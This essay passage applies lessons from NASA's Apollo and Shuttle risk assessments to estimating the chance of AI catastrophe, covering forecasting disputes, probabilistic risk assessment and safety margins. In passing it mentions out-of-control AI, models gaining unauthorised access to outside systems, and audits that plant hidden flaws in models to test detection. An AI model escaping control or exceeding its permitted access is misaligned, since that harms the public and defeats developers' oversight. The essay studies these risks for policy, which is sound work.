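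NASA's decision to give up calculating failure probabilities did more harm than the estimate. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* presents Apollo as an example for AI developers because NASA tested the spacecraft in stages and stopped for 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire. The staged testing and the pause are better precedents than the decision to give up the calculations.

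Some critics think AI estimates deserve the same distrust. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Such estimates have to be based on past cases, theory or judgement. Analysts can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know the physics that relates small impacts to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates for AI rest on judgement alone, because there are no similar past cases and no adequate theory.

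The judgements differ enormously. In a months-long tournament in 2022, participants gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Expert forecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The organisers offered money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds.

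Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show which forecasters to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which was better. The number is this large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, about events of every likelihood. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,100 forecasts would probably be enough. Forecasters can therefore show skill at predicting rare events, although being right about rare floods wouldn't show that someone could predict the effects of a superhuman AI.

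Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique or rare events can still be useful for policy. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a degree of belief. But Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that a government has to justify costly rules to people who don't share that belief, and can't do so by citing someone else's guess.

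A stronger reply is that governments can't avoid making a judgement. A government that allows a project is acting as if the risk is small enough, whether or not anyone has put a number on it. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. If nobody can tell a risk of 0.01% from one of 10%, that claim needs as much support as the opposite one. Governments may not need an exact figure, either. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 0.1%, a government can adopt it without settling whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

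Past rockets had enough in common with the Shuttle's boosters to be a useful guide, so NASA was wrong to dismiss them. The objection that there are no similar past cases is much stronger for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not excuse developers from estimating their own risk. They say they do not object to companies using forecasts, but they insist that anyone whose estimate shapes policy must be able to explain it. That requirement applies to an estimate of "very low" as much as to one of 10%.

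### Calculating the risk anyway

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have tried to adapt the method NASA took up after Challenger. Assessors start from features of an AI system, such as its abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and ask what harm each could lead to. They trace the steps from the feature to the effect on society, estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

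Wisakanto and colleagues don't claim that NASA's fault trees would work unchanged for AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way engineers can divide a power grid into generators and breakers. An AI system may also fail in ways nobody has listed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing one to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

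The bands widen quickly when assessors multiply them. If a path to disaster has three steps, and each has a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the chance of all three happening could be from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. NASA's 1995 assessment of the Shuttle, a physical machine that had been flying for 14 years, put the risk at less than a third of what Hamlin later calculated. An AI assessment would probably be further off, but it would at least show which step people disagree about.

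How analysts summarise such wide uncertainty also matters. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. It warns that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by several powers of ten, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. But weighing harm against benefit requires the average. Someone who sees a 60% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 40% chance that it is 20% can truthfully call it "probably tiny", yet should act as if it were about 8%.

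The MIRI engineer asks for the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all precautions. The engineer starts from the 5% to 10% in a survey of AI researchers and guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in research by another factor of 10. At best that leaves 50 to 100 in a million, still far above Compton's limit. The figures are rough guesses, but a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the result.

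Developers could measure some of the steps. Collman and colleagues want to know the chance that a developer fails to detect a dangerous ability. An outside team could train hidden flaws into a model, ask the developer's staff to look for them, and count how many they miss.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems that lack a scientific consensus from those where people agree on what to do but haven't done it. Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe belongs in the first group. A developer could state what range of probabilities "very low" covers without a scientific breakthrough.

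### A margin for what analysts miss

Benjamin and colleagues, working from the Shuttle's history, proposed multiplying a new system's known risk by three to five to allow for unrecognised dangers. Advanced AI partly fits their description of a system that needs the larger factor, because it uses new technology and companies build it under time pressure. But the method requires an estimate to multiply, and as of December 2025 the MIRI engineer knew of no major developer that had published anything like a concrete estimate of its residual risk. The factors also come from rockets, reactors and other machines whose accidents later showed what the analysts had missed, and AI has no comparable record.

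Multiplying also assumes that the missed risk is proportional to the known risk, which makes little sense when the known risk is tiny. Analysts could instead add a fixed 1 in 2,000 for everything they may have missed. That would be right if there was a 5% chance that their argument was wrong and the additional risk in that case was 1 in 100.

| Known risk | Total with the allowance | Equivalent multiplier |
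|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 95 | 1.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 667 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,667 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,996 | 501 |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, makes the same point more generally. When an estimated probability is low and the stakes are high, the chance of an error in the estimate often matters more than the estimate itself. If a developer claimed a risk of 1 in a million, multiplying it by five would be far too small a correction.

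Analysts could justify a multiplier for smaller failures that happen often enough to count. A developer could forecast how many times its models will gain unauthorised access to outside systems in the next year, then publish the actual number, including cases that other people discovered. After several years, the ratio of actual to forecast incidents would give a multiplier drawn from AI incidents. It might not apply to an unprecedented kind of catastrophe, but if the developer's forecasts of small incidents were repeatedly five times too low, there would be good reason to doubt its rating for large ones.
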